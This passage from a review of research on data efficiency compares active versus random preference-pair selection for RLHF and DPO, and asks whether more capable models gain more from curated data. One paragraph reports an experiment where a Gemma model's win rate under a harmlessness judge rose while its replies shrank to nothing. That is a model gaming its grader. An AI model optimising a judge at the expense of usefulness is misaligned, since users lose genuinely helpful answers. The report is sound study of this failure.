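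Asghari and colleagues cite this as evidence that current methods improve little even with much more preference data, and present their own algorithm as a solution. But Hou and colleagues found this flattening when they added prompts and kept the reward model the same, which limits the language model to what the reward model has already learned. When they instead enlarged the reward model's training set of marked solutions to mathematics problems, it became steadily better at picking the best of several answers. New questions helped more than extra solutions to old questions. Collecting more labels may therefore still help where running the language model through more prompts does not.

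### Continual updating and targeted pairs

The tenfold gain is for information-directed exploration over offline RLHF, and the two methods differ in more than how they choose pairs. The targeted method collects choices about the current model's replies, trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies to each prompt, and uses the affirmative nudge. Some of the advantage may come from this better training procedure rather than from which data people label.

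The online method is the right control for targeting because, like the information-directed method, it updates after every 64 choices, generates 16 replies and uses the nudge, but it picks the two replies at random. Its reward model has a simpler head, but the researchers found that a more complex head did not help the other methods. The difference between the online and information-directed curves is therefore a fairly good measure of how much choosing the pairs helps. According to the newsletter review, online and periodic RLHF both beat offline RLHF but did not match information-directed exploration, so targeting helped in this experiment. However, Asghari and colleagues calculate the gain only against offline RLHF, so neither 10 nor 1,000 is the gain from targeting alone.

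The periodic method is a weak comparison at small budgets. Its first round lasts 25,600 choices, so after 20,000 choices it has not yet updated the model that writes the replies. Asghari and colleagues say shorter rounds would work better but would need more retraining.

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers now train models over many rounds instead of relying on a single batch of replies from the starting model. In each round, a reward model or another language model scores new replies. The support company would already get part of the tenfold saving if it asked staff to judge the current assistant's replies instead of last year's. The remaining question is how much the ensemble would add.

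The 2024 experiment probably gives cleaner evidence on that question, because the language model never changed and the passive learner also updated its reward model as the labels arrived. Its tenfold saving had little to do with fresher replies. But the test was to find the best of 100 replies, which especially favors a rule that looks for the best replies.

The 2026 algorithm chose only which pairs of replies to compare, so it kept the coverage that makes random sampling hard to beat. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

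### When random pairs do as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month later. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative that needs no separate reward model. DPO treats the language model itself as the reward model, and the implied score of a reply *y* is

*r*(*y*) = β × ln(probability of *y* under the current model / probability of *y* under the starting model),

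where β is a constant that limits how far the model moves. DPO then fits these scores to people's choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another. The implied scores are then ln 2 and −ln 2, and the predicted chance that a person chooses the first reply is 80%. In online DPO, the current model keeps writing new replies for people or an AI judge to compare.

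Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active rule. The rule first selects the prompts where the model's replies have the lowest average probability, a sign of uncertainty, then takes the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in implied score. They used four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and two public datasets covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each run used 10,000 comparisons labelled by AI judges, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

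Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge. The active rule did worse in every test with the strongest judges, which were from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

| GPT-5 judge (Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions) | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
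| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With two of the three judges, the actively trained model did no better than the model it started from. The active rule also took 181 seconds for each round of selection and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The slowdown would matter less if people supplied the labels, since their time probably costs far more than the extra computing.

Oh and colleagues also found that a model's win rate can rise while the model gets much worse. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a harmlessness judge, its win rate rose above 70% while its average reply shrank from 206 characters to none, leaving it harmless but useless. The active rule sometimes prevented such collapses. With two of the judges, this Gemma model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard knowledge and reasoning tests under random selection, but almost nothing under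 the active rule. On general instructions, though, a Llama model lost 9 points under the active rule and gained 1 under random selection.

This is also a reason for caution about the DeepMind result. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated person to make the training choices and score the final models, and they report only win rates. Part of a higher win rate could come from learning the simulator's quirks. They also say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work, so an outside group can't easily check this.

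### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because their baselines differ. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the random pairs come from the current model, as they do in DeepMind's online method. Both selection methods in *Random Is Hard to Beat* already have the gain from collecting replies continually, so its result challenges only the part of the tenfold gain that comes from choosing pairs.

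The selection signals also differ. DeepMind's ensemble estimates what the reward model has yet to learn, while the active rule in the DPO study uses a single set of implied scores. At the start of training, the current model and the starting model are identical, so every implied score is zero and the rule can't distinguish between candidates. Later, the largest differences reflect what training has already changed. The rule also concentrates on uncertain prompts, whereas DeepMind kept a random mix. In the 2024 result, Boltzmann selection, with one reward model and no ensemble, fell well short of double Thompson sampling, which supports the view that the signal matters. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) also reports better sample efficiency from using past preference data to steer a model towards replies whose value is uncertain.

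But even with an ensemble, the pairs must suit the way the model learns. Melikidze and colleagues tested several selection rules in one system. For each prompt, 30 open models of very different sizes wrote replies, an ensemble estimated the quality of the replies, a rule chose two, and a language model judged the pair. The researchers used each resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.008 in the first column of scores and 0.02 in the second are within the noise.

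| How the rule chose the pair | DPO model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (infomax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always one small and one large model from the same family | 0.137 | 0.100 |

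For DPO, the most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones, and so were pairs of replies that were both probably good. Pairs with a large difference in quality were far better. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear winner and a clear loser give a less noisy signal than two strong replies. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the pairs with a large difference beat models trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the source of their one-sixth figure. Since the random data never matched the chosen pairs, the gain is at least 6 and may be infinite. For the reward model, matching the full random dataset took about 40,000 chosen pairs, a gain of only about 1.5.

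The method in the last row of the table weakens the case for the ensemble. It assumes that the larger model's reply is better, so it needs no labels, and it gave the best DPO result. However, it did much worse at training a reward model and with two other training algorithms.

The active rule in the DPO study also favored pairs with large differences, but all the replies in that study came from one model, so there were probably few real differences in quality, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair replies from very weak and very strong models. In their study, random pairs also did remarkably well with the two other training algorithms, but only with large datasets.

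The training method also determines how far a label's effect spreads. In DeepMind's algorithm, each batch of 64 labels improves a reward model, which then scores many other replies. About three-quarters of the reply pairs that the language model learns from in each round have no label from the simulated person. In DPO, the language model learns only from labelled pairs. A well-chosen label should help more when a reward model can apply it to other replies. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the language model without a reward model and found the results somewhat better than offline RLHF but not competitive with their online method.

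### Letting the model label the easy pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, reduce the number of human labels used within DPO itself. Their method, active direct preference optimization (ADPO), collects a human label only when the difference between the two replies' implied scores is small. At their threshold of 1.5, these are pairs where the model predicts that each reply has between about an 18% and 82% chance of being preferred. For the other pairs, the method trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if it were a human choice.

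Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared ADPO with ordinary DPO on a dataset of 62,000 labelled pairs.

| Method | Human labels | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO did slightly better than full DPO with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence for targeting. Ordinary DPO did almost as well with 35,700 labels as with the full set, because its learning curve had flattened. ADPO also trains on pseudo-labels, which the model generates itself. Without them, the chosen pairs did slightly worse than the same number of ordinary pairs, so the improvement came from the pseudo-labels. It also came from a single test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common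 falsehoods. On the average of the other five tests, ADPO was 0.3 points behind full DPO.

Ji and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified problem where a reply's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. If the best reply to every prompt beats all worse ones by at least Δ, the number of labels a learner needs is proportional to about *d*²/Δ², however many prompts it handles. It can stop asking for labels once it has learned the weights well enough to tell the best reply from the rest. The assumption is demanding because a language model can write two replies that barely differ. Halving Δ quadruples the number of labels in the bound, and the learner has to know Δ in advance.

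### Whether the budgets explain the gap

A budget of 10,000 comparisons might be too small to reveal the benefit of targeting. If the DeepMind curves follow the fitted formula, they show no gain over offline RLHF at about 2,800 choices, a gain of about fourfold at 10,000 and tenfold at 20,000. A fourfold gain should be visible in an experiment the size of *Random Is Hard to Beat*. But that figure includes the benefit of continual updating, which the random pairs in the DPO study also had, so the gain from targeting alone could be much smaller.

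A small gain would be hard to detect. If the loss rate fell with an exponent of 0.1, a rule that halved the number of labels needed would reduce a 40% loss rate only to about 37%. Win rates in the DPO study often varied by that much between seeds. Its results rule out a large, consistent benefit from the one active rule it tested, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but not a modest one.

Oh and colleagues also used the same number of comparisons in every run, so they have only one point on each learning curve and can't tell whether targeting changes its slope. The DeepMind experiment has curves for random and targeted pairs, both under continual updating. Fitting an exponent to each curve would show whether the gain from targeting alone grows with more data.

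## Do more capable models gain more from curated data?

The preference experiments vary the number of labels. The other disputed claim is that curation matters more as models become more capable, even when the amount of data stays the same. Testing it requires training a weaker and a stronger model, each on a curated dataset and, in a separate run, on a random dataset of the same size. This gives four scores, and the claim holds if the gap between the curated and random scores is wider for the stronger model. Many of the results that people cite for the claim include only two of these scores.

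### What "more capable" can mean

One model may be more capable than another because it has more parameters, was trained with more compute, or already has more skill at the task. Large models usually have all three advantages, but each affects the value of curation differently. More parameters let a model learn unusual examples without losing what it knows about common ones. More training compute often means more passes over the same data, and a model stops learning anything new from a small curated set sooner than from a large random one. A model with more prior skill learns from fewer of the examples in a random sample.

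Curation can also mean either filtering, which removes examples from a set the developer already has, or targeted collection, which adds new ones. If the support company filters its 50,000 old answers down to 5,000, a longer training run only repeats the same 5,000. The company keeps all 50,000 if it instead pays staff to answer 5,000 questions that its assistant gets wrong. Most of the evidence on capability concerns filtering.

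### Strong models and small datasets

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that a strong model needs only a little well-chosen data. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from community websites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. In a blind comparison, people judged the model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in.

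"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested data selection only on a 7-billion-parameter model. It compared training on 2,000 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange chosen with quality filters to training on 2,000 chosen without them. ChatGPT graded the resulting models' replies from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. This is a fair test of the filters because the unfiltered set is close to a random control of equal size. But the paper did not repeat the comparison on its 65-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell whether the gain would grow or shrink with model size. In the same experiments, using up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no improvement.

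*LIMIT* (2023) adds a random comparison, using the open models MPT-7B and MPT-30B. Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 random examples gave about the same results on standard benchmarks as fine-tuning on the full datasets they came from, but the resulting models did poorly when GPT-4 judged their replies. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 LIMA examples gave better replies according to GPT-4 but worse scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. Mixing 1,000 examples of each kind improved both. If a strong model can match the full dataset's results with a small random sample, the fact that it needs little data is not by itself evidence for curation.

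Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, made a similar argument about mathematical reasoning. They started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept those that much stronger models often failed to solve. They selected detailed, self-checking solutions for the remaining 817 problems. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them raised its score on the AIME competition from 16.5% to 57.1%.

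Ye and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters but weaker pretraining in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME. On the easier MATH test, it scored about 60%, compared with 94.8% for the newer model. This is the cleanest comparison of prior skill because the models were the same size and had the same fine-tuning data. It shows that a better-pretrained model gains more from 817 good examples. Testing whether it also gains more from curation would require training both models on 817 random examples.

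Their other comparisons suggest that elaborate selection added less than it appears from the headline result. Training on a large random set, 100,000 problems from the public NuminaMath collection, lowered the model's average over ten tests from 49.9 to 32.3, but that set also had much worse solutions. When they wrote solutions at five levels of quality for 500 problems, training on the best scored about 15 points higher on AIME than training on the worst. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions and only the problems varied. Training on 500 problems drawn at random from past AIME papers gave 51.5% on the 2024 competition, 5.6 points below the result with the 817 curated problems. That gap is fewer than two questions on a 30-question test, so a random draw from a well-matched pool gave most of the benefit with about 60% as many examples.

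AIME also has too few questions to separate closely matched datasets. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 of 59,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning. In the like-for-like comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 15 of 30 questions correctly (50.0%) with the 1,000 examples and 16 (53.3%) with all 59,000. The higher score of 56.7% for the smaller set comes from forcing the model to think for longer when it answers. A one-question difference is no evidence that the larger set is better, and nearly matching it with a sixtieth of the data is still impressive. These scores also come from a single base model, so they can't show how the result depends on capability.

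A more capable model can need less data without gaining more from choosing it. Suppose a weak model reaches the support company's target with 100,000 random answers or 10,000 chosen ones, and a strong model reaches it with 1,000 random answers or 100 chosen ones. The data-efficiency gain is 10 for both models, but choosing saves 90,000 answers on the weak model and 900 on the strong one, so the company would have far less reason to choose data for the strong model.

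### Filtering at two model sizes

In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued the pretraining of two mostly English models, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and TinyLlama with 1.1 billion, on Portuguese web text. They used a classifier to select documents with educational or scientific content, about 10 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 billion. They trained one version of each model on this subset twice, for a total of 20 billion tokens, and a control version on 20 billion tokens drawn at random. The table gives the average scores of all four resulting models on more than 40 Portuguese tasks.

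| Continued pretraining | 7B model | 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 10.1 |
| 20 billion random tokens | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| 100 billion tokens, unfiltered | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| 10 billion educational tokens, read twice | 37.6 | 13.7 |

With equal training, filtered text raised the 7B model's score by 4.7 points more than random text did, and the 1.1B model's by 0.7 points more. The 7B model improved by 8.4 points over its starting score with filtered text and 3.7 with random text, while the 1.1B model improved by 3.6 and 2.9. Filtered text helped the 7B model in every category of task, but it hurt the 1.1B model in five of the ten categories, including mathematics and code, the subjects closest to what the filter selected for.

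Almeida and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity. They argue that a larger model can make use of denser material, while a smaller one suffers more from the loss of variety. Their data supports this, but the two base models also had different pretraining, and LLaMA 2 began with almost three times TinyLlama's score. TinyLlama scored below zero on exam questions whichever text it was trained on, so it may have been too weak for the benefit of better text to show up in its scores. The study tested only one filter and two models, and its benchmark includes many exams, which educational text resembles. The larger model's exam scores rose by 8 points, more than its scores in any other category.

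### Easy and difficult answers

For fine-tuning, the closest equivalent is *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, which keeps the questions fixed and changes only the answers. Two strong models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, generated answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. The researchers built two training sets, one with the answer to each problem to which the model being trained assigned the highest probability, and one with the answer to which it assigned the lowest. They fine-tuned five models on each set and tested them on ten collections of questions. The table shows the average lead of the least probable answers over the most probable ones in percentage points, so a negative number means the most probable answers worked better.

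| Model in training | After one pass over the data | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | −8.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | −10.9 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | −7.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | −4.0 | 1.5 |

Difficult answers became more useful as models grew and as training went on. After training on them, the smallest models tended to repeat the question or get stuck in a loop, while the 7B model worked through the problem and reached an answer.

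This is good evidence that the best selection rule depends on the model, but weaker evidence that the choice of rule matters more for better models. Choosing between the two rules changed the 1.5B model's score by about 8 points and the 8B model's by 1.5 points, so on this measure the choice mattered less as models improved. The comparison also has no random control. The five models come from three families, one of them specialized in mathematics, which confounds size with prior skill. Each figure also uses the best of up to 20 saved versions of a model, picked by its score on the test itself, which can easily produce a one-point lead by chance.

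The larger fine-tuning experiments each used one model size. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the ZGCM Team fine-tuned a 7.39-billion-parameter model on three versions of one instruction dataset.

| Filtering | Examples | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic format checks | 2.08 million | 67.78 |
| Moderate | 1.83 million | 67.98 |
| Strict | 1.15 million | 68.83 |

The strictest filter gave the best average score with 45% fewer examples, but only because the score on one test, BBH, rose by 10 points. The average on the other five tests fell from 69.6 to 68.9, with a 6-point drop on HumanEval+, a programming test. There was no comparison with a random set of 1.15 million examples, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of using less data.

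*Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on small selected subsets could beat fine-tuning on the full pool for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and leaves larger models to future work. Open models now reach hundreds of billions of parameters, so most of this evidence covers a narrow range of relatively small models.

### Why large models can do without a filter

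The pretraining evidence against the claim is more systematic. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), researchers at Stanford took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them. On a sample of 670 million tokens, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

- English text only, which kept 28% of the tokens
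- removal of repetitive documents (45%)
- removal of documents with too few common English words (50%)
- RefinedWeb, a published recipe that combines such rules (13%)
- DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier (2%).

The researchers trained each model for many different lengths of time and recorded its best result. At 15 million parameters, the raw text was still behind four of the filtered versions after 100 billion tokens of training and seemed unlikely to catch up. From 330 million parameters up, the raw text overtook all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner with larger models. The test was next-word prediction on cleaned, educational and textbook-like text, so the filtered versions did worse even on text like the text the filters were meant to keep. DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left after filtering, which might have been too few for any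 model, so the researchers also tried it with 100 million, and the raw text still did better.

Raw text needs more training to overtake filtered text when the data pool is larger. The researchers compared raw text with RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset, on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool. Extending the trend to the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that raw text would need about 10^30 operations to overtake filtered text, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. Filtering is therefore still the better choice at the compute available to developers.

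The explanation has several parts. A filter throws away information along with the junk, and a model that trains for long enough can extract that information. A large model also has room to keep the two apart. The paper illustrates this with a simple linear model that has to learn *k* unrelated tasks and has a capacity of *r*, meaning that it can represent *r* independent patterns. If *r* is at least *k*, it can learn every task perfectly, and adding a junk task costs it nothing. If *r* is smaller, its unavoidable extra error is

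σ²₍r+1₎ + σ²₍r+2₎ + … ,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. The small model has to give up the weakest patterns, and a strong junk pattern can displace a weak useful one. A filter helps by clearing the junk out of the way.

Curated data also becomes less useful as a model trains on it repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues trained models to match images to captions. A popular filter kept the 10% of their 128 million image-caption pairs whose captions fitted best. After 128 million training examples, models trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks than models trained on the unfiltered data. Past about 450 million examples, the models trained on unfiltered data scored higher. By then, a model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, or each unfiltered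 pair about four times.

They describe the decline with a half-life τ. If fresh data from a pool reduces error with exponent *b*, the same data after *k* repeats has exponent *b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ). With a half-life of five passes, for example, 30 repeats would cut the exponent to 1/64. The best strictness therefore depended on compute. Keeping the top 10–20% by caption match worked best for a run of 32 million examples, and keeping 40% worked best for 640 million. Model size stayed the same in these runs, so the result applies only to training compute.

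Filtering can help even when no text repeats. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) tested classifier-based filters with enough data to train every model on each document only once. Most of the models had 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on a science quiz, but often made the models worse at predicting the high-quality text that the classifier had learned to recognize. The researchers argue that clean data helps mainly because models can learn from it more easily in a limited training run. If training were perfect, a model would always do best when trained on data like the data it faces in use.

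These results are consistent with those of Almeida and colleagues, whose 7B model did better when trained on filtered text. That model read the unfiltered Portuguese corpus only once. The corpus was ten times the size of the largest pool in the Stanford experiments, where a 1B model needed ten passes to reach the crossover. The Portuguese experiment therefore probably stopped well short of any crossover.

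Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, examined the shape of the curves directly. They trained more than 2,000 models, of 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of web text and fitted the formula

loss = (data coefficient) / tokens^(data exponent) + (size coefficient) / parameters^(size exponent) + constant.

Cleaning the text changed the exponents as well as the coefficients. With only a first filter based on perplexity, the size exponent was 0.26 and the data exponent was 0.23. Also removing offensive pages, garbled pages and exact duplicates raised the size exponent to 0.34 and lowered the data exponent to 0.16. Taken literally, these fits imply that each added parameter helped more on cleaner text and each added token helped less. They also imply that the part of the loss due to limited model size was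 about 56% as large on the cleaner text as on the text with only the first filter at 100 million parameters, and 39% as large at 8 billion. The relative advantage of cleaning therefore grew with model size, while the absolute difference shrank. In the same way, an accuracy gap can shrink while a data-efficiency gain grows.

But these exponents are unreliable for extrapolation. Each coefficient tended to rise and fall with its exponent, which also happens when changes in one offset changes in the other in a fit over a limited range. The filters' rankings on any one component agreed only moderately across test sets. Ardalani and colleagues' more reliable finding is that the curves often cross, so the best dataset at one scale may not be the best at another. They advise developers to test a filter near the scale where they will use it.

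### How far this carries over to fine-tuning

The Portuguese, Common Crawl and text-quality experiments all concern pretraining or its continuation, and the image-caption experiments train models from scratch. Bad data is different in fine-tuning, where each example states what the model should answer and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Most junk on the web, by contrast, is irrelevant or badly formatted, and a large model can learn to recognize a garbled page. False statements do more damage, but in a small check of web documents related to exam questions, the Stanford researchers found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as contradicted it.

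Their paper gives a formula for this case. It treats a large, well-trained model as taking a vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let *p* be the share of those examples with the right answer. Let *k* be the fraction of wrong examples that a filter keeps divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. Filtering then improves the model's log loss by

−ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*).

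If 95% of the support company's old refund decisions are right, a perfect filter (*k* = 0) improves the model by 0.05. If 60% are right, it improves the model by 0.51. A filter that keeps right and wrong answers equally often gains nothing. One that prefers difficult examples, and so keeps wrong answers five times as often as right ones, makes the model worse by 0.18 when 95% of the decisions are right. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, so under these assumptions wrong answers are no less harmful to a more capable model, and filtering them out stays useful at any scale.

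Filtering also saves less compute in fine-tuning. A web crawl supplies more text than most developers have the compute to train on, but the support company can train on all 50,000 of its old answers, so it has little reason to discard correct ones, however capable its model is.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, offer a more general test of whether a gain from curation will last. Curation gives "acceleration" if the model reaches the same final performance with less data, and "advancement" if it raises the final performance. They prove that advancement is impossible when the uncurated training data has the same distribution as the target, because a model trained on unlimited uncurated data already has the lowest achievable error. If the two distributions differ, a selection rule that corrects the difference can give a lasting gain.

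To detect a gap before curating the data, they train one model on the uncurated data and compare its loss on the target with its loss on data it has seen. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so they subtract the same difference for a reference model. If the result is near zero, curation will probably only speed up learning. On SlimPajama, a collection of pretraining text from seven sources, the result was 0.076, which they treat as no gap. Training on equal amounts from each source gave a perplexity of 19.71. Five methods for optimizing the mixture gave between 19.66 and 20.17, and the variation between runs was about 0.16. In their experiments, the gains from curation tended to shrink as the training budget grew when the gap was near zero, and to persist when the gap was larger.

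This probably explains part of the disagreement. General Portuguese web text differs from a benchmark full of exams, so educational filtering could bring the training data closer to the test. NuminaMath's short solutions differ from the long reasoning that helps a model on AIME. The support company's random sample of real customer questions differs very little from next year's questions, unless its products change. If this explanation is right, a more capable assistant would not gain a lasting advantage from a filtered version of that sample, though it might still learn faster.

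### The last few errors

There are two opposing arguments about models that are already good at a task. The first is that targeting can add little to them. An assistant that answers 99% of questions correctly can improve by at most one percentage point, whatever data it is trained on. Pretraining may also have taught a strong model so much that any reasonable sample is enough to teach it the rest, which could explain why random pairs did so well in the DPO experiments. Hou and colleagues found that larger language models gained less than smaller ones from the same reward model, which is consistent with this argument.

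The other argument is that a better model's remaining errors are so rare that only targeted collection can find them. The same argument is made for larger datasets, on the grounds that mistakes become rarer as data is added.

As models improve, the remaining accuracy gains shrink but take more random questions to achieve. Targeted collection becomes more valuable with capability only if people's success rate at finding failures falls by a smaller proportion than the model's error rate on random questions. Dividing the success rate by the error rate gives the number of failures targeting finds for each one found by the same number of random questions. Suppose staff can fool an assistant with a 20% error rate on half of their attempts. Targeting then finds 2.5 times as many failures per question. If they can fool a stronger assistant, with a 1% error rate, on 10% of attempts, the ratio rises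 to 10. If they succeed on only 2%, it falls to 2.

Labeling errors make this worse. Suppose staff mislabel 2% of refund requests at random, and the company adds every disagreement between the assistant and the staff to the next training set. When the assistant is wrong on 20% of requests, about 8% of those disagreements are staff errors. When it is wrong on 1%, about two-thirds are. The selection method that worked well for the weaker assistant would then train the stronger one mostly on staff errors. The company could have several people check each disputed case, which costs more per example but is needed for only a few.

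Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers largely avoids this trouble, since a program, not a person, checks the answers. Developers of capable models already routinely target the problems they use for this training. The ZGCM Team, for example, had the model attempt each candidate problem before reinforcement learning began and removed those it already solved frequently. During training, the team also replaced problems on which every attempt received the same reward. A better model solves more of any fixed collection, so this kind of targeting removes a larger share of it and the developer needs more new, harder problems.
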